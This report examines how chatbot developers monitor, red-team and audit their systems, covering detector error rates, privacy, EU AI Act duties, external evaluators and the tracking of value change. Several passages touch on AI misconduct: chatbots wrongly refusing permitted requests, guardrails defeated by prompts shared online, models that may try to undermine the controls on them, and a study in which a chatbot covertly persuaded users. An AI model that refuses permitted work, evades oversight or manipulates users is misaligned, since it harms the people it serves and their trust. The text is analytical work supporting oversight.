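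If the developer blocked every flagged conversation automatically, it would interrupt about 53 innocent ones for each violation it stopped. If people checked every flag first, at five minutes each, a service that receives 10 million conversations a day would need more than 4,200 hours of review daily, or about 700 people working six hours each.

A second review stage can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower and more careful model reads each flagged conversation and keeps 90% of the real violations but only 2% of the false alarms. People then have 1,855 flags to read, and nearly half are correct. The 2% rate depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If both react to the same words, the second might keep 20% of the false alarms, and the improvement would be much smaller.

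| | First detector alone | Second stage, different mistakes | Second stage, similar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags left for people to read | 50,945 | 1,855 | 10,854 |
| Real violations among them | 950 | 855 | 855 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.9% | 46% | 7.9% |
| Violations missed altogether | 50 | 145 | 145 |
| Hours of human reading | 4,245 | 155 | 905 |

The extra stage also dismisses 95 real violations, and it cannot recover the 50 that the first detector missed. Those 50 are spread among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, about one in 199,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those conversations at random would have a 0.5% chance of finding a violation.

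Developers therefore need another way to estimate how many violations they miss. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where it knows the right answer. These tests cover only the kinds of violation that somebody has already seen or imagined, so the true miss rate may be higher.

Random samples of conversations work well for finding common faults. If a chatbot wrongly refuses one permitted request in 100, a sample of 1,000 conversations should contain about ten of these refusals. A developer that reads only flagged conversations could miss the problem, because a filter for harmful replies would not normally flag a polite refusal.

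### Harm spread over many messages

The arithmetic above assumes that a reviewer can judge each conversation on its own. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that in education, therapy and care, harm often builds up through replies that are each acceptable. Their example is a mental health chatbot that is told to recommend professional help when a user may be at risk, but fails to when the signs accumulate over several turns.

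OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional dependence in teenagers is hard to monitor for the same reason. Few reviewers would object to one message telling a lonely 15-year-old that the chatbot enjoys their conversations. Several hundred such messages in a month might well break the rule, but a filter that checks one reply at a time would allow them all.

Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model that observes the whole interaction, checks each proposed reply against outside rules, and can block it, ask for another or redirect the conversation. They tried versions of this in small talk, autism therapy at home and calming distressed pupils in schools. They do not offer an absolute guarantee, because the second model has to estimate what is going on and social norms are hard to define precisely.

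Deliberate misuse can also be spread across many requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone planning a cyberattack, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from them as from anyone else. One such request raises the probability that an account belongs to an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is far too low to act on. But eight such requests, if independent, multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, and raise the probability to about 40%. A system that checks each request and then deletes it can't accumulate this evidence. If the attacker divides the requests among eight accounts, the developer must also connect the accounts.

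*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts. The posts led OpenAI to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts promoting a supposed research institute, whose website contained copied academic work and an index that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the campaign seems to have reached few people. A filter that judged each post separately would probably have found little wrong with any of them.

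### Who may read the conversations?

A developer has to store conversations to connect evidence over time, and nearly all of them belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts, and sometimes involves a customer's stolen login details. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to accept a model with this condition.

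Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets the customer store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer's own staff to investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The three main parts (customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review) are each optional. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta.

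Banks helped design Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Scott DePasquale, who runs a security group for large financial companies, told Help Net Security that the questions included "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look" (*Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). OpenAI had announced a similar product, Private Safety Processing, in August. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes it as a way to detect misuse without exposing sensitive conversations. The Stack, a technology news site, compared the two products because both let customers control where their data is stored.

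The arrangement solves a problem for a bank, whose security staff are already cleared to read confidential material. It also gives the customer more responsibility for catching its own misconduct. If a company's managers were misusing Claude, the flags would go to their own organisation. Anthropic may also learn less about its detector's mistakes, because the customer's staff now clear the false alarms.

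None of this helps a 15-year-old, who has no cloud account or security department. A log of questions about contraception could seriously harm a teenager if a parent or a hacker obtained it, and teenagers who know strangers may read their questions might not ask them. Removing names only partly solves the problem. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that timestamps and details of a user's activity can reveal who the user is.

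Developers can instead study summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. Summaries protect individuals better but lose detail, and Clio cannot establish what a user intended. For teenagers' health questions, a reasonable compromise might be to review a small random sample of conversations, with identifying details removed, and delete it by a short deadline. This would be enough to measure common refusals, but it would miss harm that develops over months.

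### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to monitor them. According to a summary by the compliance company Standard Intelligence, Article 72 requires providers to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

The high-risk rules were due to take effect from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The law firm Cooley lists the new dates:

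- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement
- **2 August 2028** for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and toys
- **2 August 2030** for high-risk systems intended for public authorities

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The monitoring duty, Article 72, is in a different chapter, but it probably has little practical effect until those sections apply, because they include the test for whether a system is high-risk. The European Parliament said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support were ready. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of the same lack of standards.

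A general chatbot that answers a teenager's question would usually fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and providers of the most capable models must also track and report serious incidents. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If such images are a foreseeable result of how a system works, its provider needs safeguards that prevent them and "correct observed or reported misuse". A company in xAI's position with Grok would therefore have to act on reports of misuse as well as prohibit it in its terms.

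The United States has no equivalent general duty, although a White House memorandum includes continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. The NIST report, published in March 2026, lists problems and open questions and is not binding.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* connects the company's practices to the AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it also covers a Californian law on advanced AI, and that OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This threshold is sensible for catastrophes, but a policy that left a million teenagers slightly worse informed would never reach it.

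### Signs that the policy is out of date

The monitoring described so far, voluntary or compulsory, checks a system's behaviour against existing rules. Even the data that Article 72 requires are meant to show whether a system still complies with the Act. If most parents and doctors came to want franker answers about sex than the policy allows, a perfect detector would still pass every cautious answer and report the franker ones as violations.

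Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to detect when a model becomes "stale", but Rao and colleagues treat this as a question about declining performance. Anthropic updates its Usage Policy and classifiers based on how people use its models. Usage records are good evidence of new products and new kinds of abuse, but weaker evidence of changing values, since people often ask for things they would not defend.

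A developer can get better evidence from material it already has, if it separates objections to how a rule was applied from objections to the rule:

| Signal | Suggests faulty enforcement | Suggests an outdated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Reviewers find that the filter misapplied the rule | Reviewers uphold the decision, but more users object to the rule |
| Complaints about refusals | The policy permitted the request | The policy forbade the request, and such complaints are increasing |
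| Disagreement among reviewers | They interpret the wording differently | They agree on the meaning but increasingly disagree about whether the rule is right |
| Repeated surveys | More users report refusals of permitted requests | Public answers to the same question move away from the rule |
| Differences between groups | The filter makes more mistakes with one group's language | One group increasingly rejects a rule that others accept |

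Complaints about over-refusal show why the sorting is necessary. If the policy allowed the refused request, the complaint is valid and the developer needs to enforce the existing policy better. If the policy did forbid the request, the reviewer rejects the complaint, and most systems would close the case. But these rejected complaints are the most likely to show that the policy itself needs to be reconsidered, so the developer should keep them and count them by policy clause.

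Reviewers can provide similar evidence if the developer asks them both whether each reply breaks the policy and whether the policy should allow it. Suppose 95% of reviewers agree in both 2026 and 2028 that a certain reply breaks the policy, while the share who would allow it rises from 30% to 55%. The wording is still clear, but the reviewers' view of the policy has changed. But reviewers are a small and unusual group, and a change in whom the developer hires could produce the same result.

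Appeals are useful only if users can make them and somebody records the outcome. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information about how developers respond to violations of their policies or whether they offer appeals. The people who notice a pattern also need a way to reach the people who write the rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that combines experts in policy, enforcement, data science and engineering, which should make this easier.

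A larger difficulty is that the people who complain may not represent all users. Participants in the NIST workshops expected that most people would ignore automatic requests for feedback, and that those who replied would mainly be unhappy. Others don't report problems because it is too much trouble or because they don't know they can.

Complaint counts can be misleading about which group objects more to a rule. For example, a million adults and a million teenagers might use the same chatbot. If 2% of the adults object to a rule and one in ten of those who object complains, the adults make 2,000 complaints. If 20% of the teenagers object but only one in 200 of those who object complains, the teenagers make 1,000. The adults would make twice as many complaints even though the teenagers are ten times as likely to object.

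A developer can correct for this by regularly asking a random sample of users the same questions, including users who have never complained. It should also survey people who don't use the product, such as parents and doctors, because a rule about teenagers affects them too. To compare groups, the developer has to know something about its users, which again conflicts with privacy. Asking volunteers for their age group in a separate survey is less intrusive than inferring it from their conversations.

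These signals also need a threshold for action and a person responsible for responding. For instance, a developer could promise that if most surveyed parents and doctors reject a clause two years running, the person in charge of the policy will reconsider it within 60 days and publish the decision. The engineer on night duty should be able to restore yesterday's filter but not rewrite the rule. Workshop participants asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and the sensible interval depends on what the developer measures. An alert about a cyberattack needs attention within minutes, while appeals might need a monthly count and public attitudes a yearly survey.

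## What does continuous red teaming require?

Red teams try to find faults before people run into them, whereas monitoring finds them afterwards. NIST wants red teaming to be continuous. One of the fullest accounts of the work is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations by the AI red team Microsoft set up in 2018. Its advice is based on experience and five case studies, and it does not measure how much harm the testing prevented.

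### One round from start to finish

Suppose a developer has added the exception that lets its chatbot give teenagers clinical advice about condoms, and wants to test it before release.

The team first chooses which harms and users to consider. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the damage a failure could do and working backwards, since a team that starts from attack methods may find faults that matter little in practice. Here the damage might be an erotic story sent to a child, wrong medical advice, or a cold reply that puts a frightened teenager off seeing a doctor. The users include teenagers with honest questions and people trying to trick the chatbot. Microsoft's team plays both roles. It considers harmful text probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

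These choices determine whom to recruit. A sexual health nurse can spot bad advice, a youth worker knows how teenagers phrase things, and a security engineer knows how people get around filters. Adults should play the teenagers, because nobody should ask a 15-year-old to try to get an AI model to write erotica.

The testers then talk to the chatbot and record each reply, along with the policy and model versions that produced it. They need to try each prompt repeatedly because the chatbot can answer it differently each time. If a prompt produces a bad reply 1% of the time, 50 attempts have only a 40% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires 299 attempts.

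Next, the team judges the replies against the written policy and reports the failures. At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and the product teams fix them. After a fix, testers should repeat the original attempts, try reworded versions, and ask similar questions that the policy permits, to check that the chatbot doesn't now refuse them. Microsoft ran several such rounds on its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can introduce new risks.

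Finally, the developer keeps every failure as a permanent test and reruns it automatically on later versions. This stops old faults from returning unnoticed, but it can also preserve old values. Suppose an early test counts a frank answer about contraception as a failure, and the developer later changes the policy to allow frank answers. The test will still report the correct behaviour as a fault, and engineers may reverse it by mistake. Each saved test should therefore name the policy clause it enforces, so the team can review the expected answer whenever that clause changes.

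### When to start a new round

| Trigger | What may have changed | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Old fixes may be lost, and new abilities bring new risks | Saved failures, then the new abilities |
| New tool | The system can reach material or take actions it couldn't before | What the tool can open, send or change |
| New market | Language, customs and local ideas of harm | Cases written by local testers |
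| New law | Which replies are illegal | Conversations close to the new legal limit |
| Public controversy | More people know of a weakness, or object to a rule | The reported fault, then similar features |

Companies should repeat red teaming when they upgrade a model, because a more capable model may not be safer. Microsoft found that larger Phi-3 models generally followed users' instructions better, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to manipulate. Controversies at other companies should also prompt new tests. When people used Grok to undress strangers in photographs, every company with an image editor had a reason to test its own product that week.

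Values can shift for years without setting off any of these triggers, so a developer also needs rounds of red teaming at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year. These rounds need some newly recruited testers, because testers who have spent years applying a policy may come to share its assumptions.

### What people and machines each do well

Microsoft launched so many AI products that testing them all by hand became impractical. Its red team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations on a prompt, runs automated attacks and scores the replies. Automated testing works well for repeating attempts thousands of times, estimating how often a fault occurs and rerunning saved failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can score replies on simple matters, such as whether they contain explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

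People are better than programs at noticing harms that nobody has listed. A program that checks for erotica would pass a reply that made a teenager ashamed to visit a clinic, but a youth worker would probably object. Human testers don't need advanced mathematics, because simple handwritten prompts often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's internal workings. Microsoft's team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. Such work can define a new category of harm that developers can then measure with automated tests.

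Human testing is expensive. If each conversation takes ten minutes, 3,000 conversations take 500 hours. Having three people judge each one for five minutes adds 750 hours, and repeating everything in five languages brings the total to 6,250 hours. A developer on a limited budget could have people find new kinds of failure and settle doubtful cases, and use machines to count the failures it already understands.

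Red teaming can also harm the people who do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material and need mental health support and ways to step back from it. Automated scoring can reduce their exposure, though someone still has to check a sample of the scores.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a chatbot to write an erotic story for a teenage user, and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher rate. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of one in a million would take 3 million attempts without a failure.

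The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers had only 30 ideas and a machine produced 100 variations of each. If all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made 30 attempts, and the upper bound is about 10%. Missed failures also raise the bound. If the automated judge overlooks a fifth of the failures, 3,000 attempts with no detected failures give an upper bound of 1 in 800.

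Above all, a red-teaming result applies only to attempts like those the testers made, and attackers choose their own. If ten of a million possible prompts defeat a guardrail, testers who pick 3,000 at random have a 97% chance of finding none of the ten. An attacker who learns one of them from an online forum can use it every time. Red teaming is therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out.

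### When testers disagree about what counts as a failure

A security test often has a clear outcome, such as whether a private file left the system. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that harm from what a chatbot writes can be "highly subjective", and that judging it requires a detailed policy. For example, two testers might disagree about whether leaving out a suggestion to talk to a parent should make an answer about condoms fail or pass.

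The choice of testers can decide the result. Suppose three testers decide by majority vote whether to flag a story about a happy gay couple as immoral, and their views match Gallup's 2026 figures, in which 60% of Republicans and at most 19% of Democrats call gay or lesbian relations wrong. Three randomly chosen Republicans would flag the story 65% of the time, and three Democrats at most 9%. A larger panel would be more consistent but not more neutral. For example, 101 Republicans would flag the story about 98% of the time.

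Value questions therefore need a separate procedure. Testers should judge each case independently before discussing it, and say whether they disagree about what the policy means or whether it is right. The team should record how each group voted as well as the majority verdict. It also needs a third result besides pass and fail, "disputed", for cases that the people responsible for the policy should consider before engineers try to fix them.

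Microsoft tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. But this is little evidence about languages with far less training text, and it doesn't show whether the rules themselves suit other cultures. A translated test can show whether a chatbot applies an American rule in Chinese, but only people who know Chinese culture can judge whether the rule makes sense there.

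To test GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked in four phases from March to June, and tested the full iPhone app in the last one. The coverage was broad, but many languages probably had only a few testers, too few to show how speakers of the same language disagree.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from Mozilla.ai, tested guardrails as well as chatbots. Three chatbots answered 30 scenarios about refugees and asylum seekers, each written in both English and Farsi. Three guardrails then judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi one, giving 1,080 verdicts. If a guardrail judges the same answer differently under the two policies, the policy's language is the likely cause. An author fluent in Farsi provided the human baseline, but one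 person's scores cannot show how much Farsi speakers disagree. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), Mozilla.ai argued that guardrails need as much scrutiny as models, and that they need tools such as web search to be reliable in real use.

Public exercises bring in many more people. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people tested eight language models in over 17,000 conversations. A crowd like this can find faults that a company's staff would miss. But people who attend a hacker conference are not representative of the public, so their verdicts are a poor guide to public values.

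### Is red teaming mostly for show?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed research and recent industry exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that the term "red teaming" covers very different activities. A company can say it has red teamed a model after an afternoon with ten employees or after months with a hundred specialists. Feffer and colleagues accept that the practice can be valuable, but argue that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", and they offer a set of questions for planning future exercises. A developer could reduce the vagueness by publishing who tested which version, for how long, with what access, and what they counted as a failure.

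Another criticism is that red teams concentrate on clever attacks and neglect ordinary use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to the narrow focus on flaws in the model itself, which are only part of what can go wrong. Microsoft's red team partly answers this by testing whole products and playing ordinary users. In one test, it gave an image generator ordinary prompts for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their sex. It ran each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women in the results. But testers can only imitate ordinary use, so developers also need monitoring to find out what people actually do.

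The charge that red teaming is theatre is harder to rebut when a company ignores its testers. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers had doubts about it. Good testing did not help because nobody had to act on the results. A developer can guard against this by deciding, before each round of testing, which results would delay the launch and who could overrule that decision.

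### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company's own red team has reasons to go easy on a product its employer wants to sell. Outside testers have more freedom but usually less access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees.

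In October, Anthropic started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

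Two METR reviews of Anthropic show that deeper access can produce a better-informed verdict that readers are less able to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence.

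Money and personal ties complicate evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026) nevertheless argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed the ties itself. The October terms, which came after this criticism, ruled out a veto but did not give METR power to stop anything.

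Anthropic has a different relationship with the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays for the work directly, that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but until either exists, Accenture will be assessing a company that is both its client and its supplier.

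In November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms vary, and Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential.

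Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, can request redactions, and bars publication of results on models used only inside the company. Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

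Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the original promise.

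### The White House deadline for auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, also described the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, so the companies are due to hire their auditors before the standards are due.

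An auditor usually checks whether a company does what it has promised, while a red team tries to make the product fail. The outside assessments announced so far concentrate on dangers such as deception and loss of control, so they are unlikely to cover a chatbot's evasive answer to a 15-year-old. An auditor could still improve the testing of such answers without deciding what teenagers should hear. It could check that the developer held the rounds it promised, recruited the testers it described, and fixed each failure or explained why not. It could also check what happened to the disputed cases, which a developer might otherwise leave unresolved for years.

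## How can moral change be told from noise or manipulation?

If three testers fail a chatbot's answer about contraception in May and pass the same answer in June, their values may have changed, or their judgments may just vary from day to day. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people contradict themselves on identical moral questions. Participants read about pairs of imaginary patients and chose who should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including the years of life each would gain, their number of dependent children and their record of violent crime.

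Each session had 60 pairs, plus attention checks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who passed the checks and completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

Keswani and colleagues measured stability in two ways. Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most common answer to a case, so someone who sees a case ten times and picks Patient A eight times scores 0.8. Model stability is how consistently a person weighs the eight features. To measure it, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about new pairs of patients, after allowing for chance. This agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions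 grew.

People answered most consistently when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less consistent when the features were evenly split or when they took longer to decide. Inconsistency can therefore be a sign of a hard question as well as of carelessness. This is a problem for developers because they most need people's judgement on borderline cases, where any single answer is least reliable.

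Unstable people were also harder for AI to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group grew as more time passed after training.

The sessions spanned about two weeks, so the study measures instability but not change between generations. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one caused by clearer priorities, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

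### When noise cancels out

Poll totals can stay steady even when many people change their answers. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people support a rule, and on any day each person has a 10% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer. About 70 supporters will say no and 30 opponents will say yes, so a poll of all 1,000 will show about 660 in favour. If nobody's underlying view changes, a poll a year later will show about 660 again. About 180 people will have answered the two polls differently, but the totals will usually differ by fewer than 30.

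This kind of noise makes real change look smaller. If 50 supporters truly changed their minds, the poll would show a fall of only about 40. But the noise cancels out only if people waver independently. A shocking news story or a change in question order can push many people the same way at once, and a bigger sample does not correct for that.

Most polls also question different people each time, which adds sampling error. Gallup measured support for same-sex marriage at 71% in 2022 and 65% in 2026. If each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the six-point fall barely exceeds it. Even this comparison slightly overstates the evidence for a real fall, because 71% was the highest reading in the series and so more likely than the others to have been high by chance.

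Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends looking at a run of polls and checking that other surveys show the same change. Gallup's five readings from 2022 to 2026 were 71%, 71%, 69%, 68% and 65%. No single yearly fall exceeds the margin of error, and in 2024 Gallup called 69% "statistically similar" to the record. But a straight line fitted to all five readings falls by 1.5 points a year, with a margin of about 1.3, which is somewhat better evidence of a decline than the first and last polls alone. The General Social Survey's decline on a related question is further evidence. By contrast, a developer who rewrote a rule after Gallup recorded a fall from 67% in 2018 to 63% in 2019 would probably have been reacting to noise, because support was back at 67% a year later.

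The 18-point fall among Republicans, from 55% to 37%, is much clearer. If Gallup interviewed about 300 Republicans each time, the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points. However, a developer who searches 20 groups for a shift should expect about one to pass the usual significance test by chance.

A series of polls can show that a population's views have shifted, but not whether individuals have changed for good. To find that out, researchers interview the same people several times. If someone's answer changes at the second interview, they should repeat the new answer at the third if the change is lasting, or drift back to the first answer if it was temporary. Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) develops a test based on this difference. Their related study, *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture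 Using Panel Data*, covered 183 survey questions, and its results fit the idea that people have settled views somewhat better than the idea that they actively update them. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to longer studies that do find changes after major life transitions. Developers should therefore expect many changed answers to revert, but should not assume that adults' values are fixed.

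### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Sometimes a developer should not simply follow a shift in values, even if the shift is real and lasting. Suppose support for frank sex education fell because a popular chatbot had for years left out the arguments for it without telling users. If the chatbot's developer then tightened its rules to match public opinion, it would be responding to a change it had caused.

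The researcher Nora Ammann calls this the value change problem. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate value change or prevent legitimate change. She bases this on three premises: human values can change, some ways of changing them are acceptable and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change.

Legitimacy in this sense depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are better. Someone who regrets the fall in support for same-sex marriage can still accept it as legitimate. Gallup notes that the fall came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes, and most people would consider open political argument a fair way to change minds.

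Three common criteria are whether people endorse the change on reflection, whether they had accurate and balanced information, and whether they were free from coercion. They often give different answers:

| How someone's view changed | Endorsed on reflection? | Well informed? | Free from coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father comes to support same-sex marriage after his daughter comes out | Probably | Yes | Yes |
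| A chatbot changes his mind with true but one-sided replies | Probably | No | Yes, but he does not know about the pressure |
| A sect isolates a recruit until he accepts its beliefs | Yes, by his new values | No | No |
| A child absorbs her parents' values | Often | Partly | Not entirely |
| A moving story, which turns out to be invented, changes a reader's mind | Perhaps not, once she finds out | No | Yes |

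Reflection is a weak test by itself because people reflect with the values they have at the time. A recruit to a sect will approve of his conversion afterward, while a man about to lose a prejudice might have objected beforehand. *Choosing for changing selves I* describes the same difficulty for someone deciding whether to have a child, since parenthood may change the values they would use to judge the decision. Some legitimate changes also cannot be fully voluntary, because children do not choose their first values.

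A more practical test is whether a person would keep the new view after learning exactly how they came to hold it. The father would probably still support same-sex marriage if reminded that his daughter had changed his mind, but he might reconsider if he learned that a company had instructed its chatbot to change it. The test is imperfect, since a thoroughly indoctrinated person would pass it and people sometimes cling to a view out of pride. But developers can still take a usable rule from it, which is to avoid influencing users in ways that they, as developers, would be unwilling to disclose.

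AI could also block legitimate change without persuading anyone. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical case in which developers make assistants more soothing in political conversations. If earlier training had treated some communities' anger about policing as unsafe or abusive, the new setting might mute that anger more than anger about taxes. Other people would then hear less of the testimony that might have changed their minds. This would be a form of value lock-in.

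### How far can AI move opinion?

Chatbots are persuasive when people discuss politics with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that, on British political issues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) analysed 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people and found that leading models changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did.

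In such experiments, the researchers make sure the conversation happens. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they don't. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

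Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the estimated shift in the vote would have been 1 percentage point from the stealth persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

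The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject came up, the chatbot usually mentioned it only briefly. Compared with the ordinary group, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

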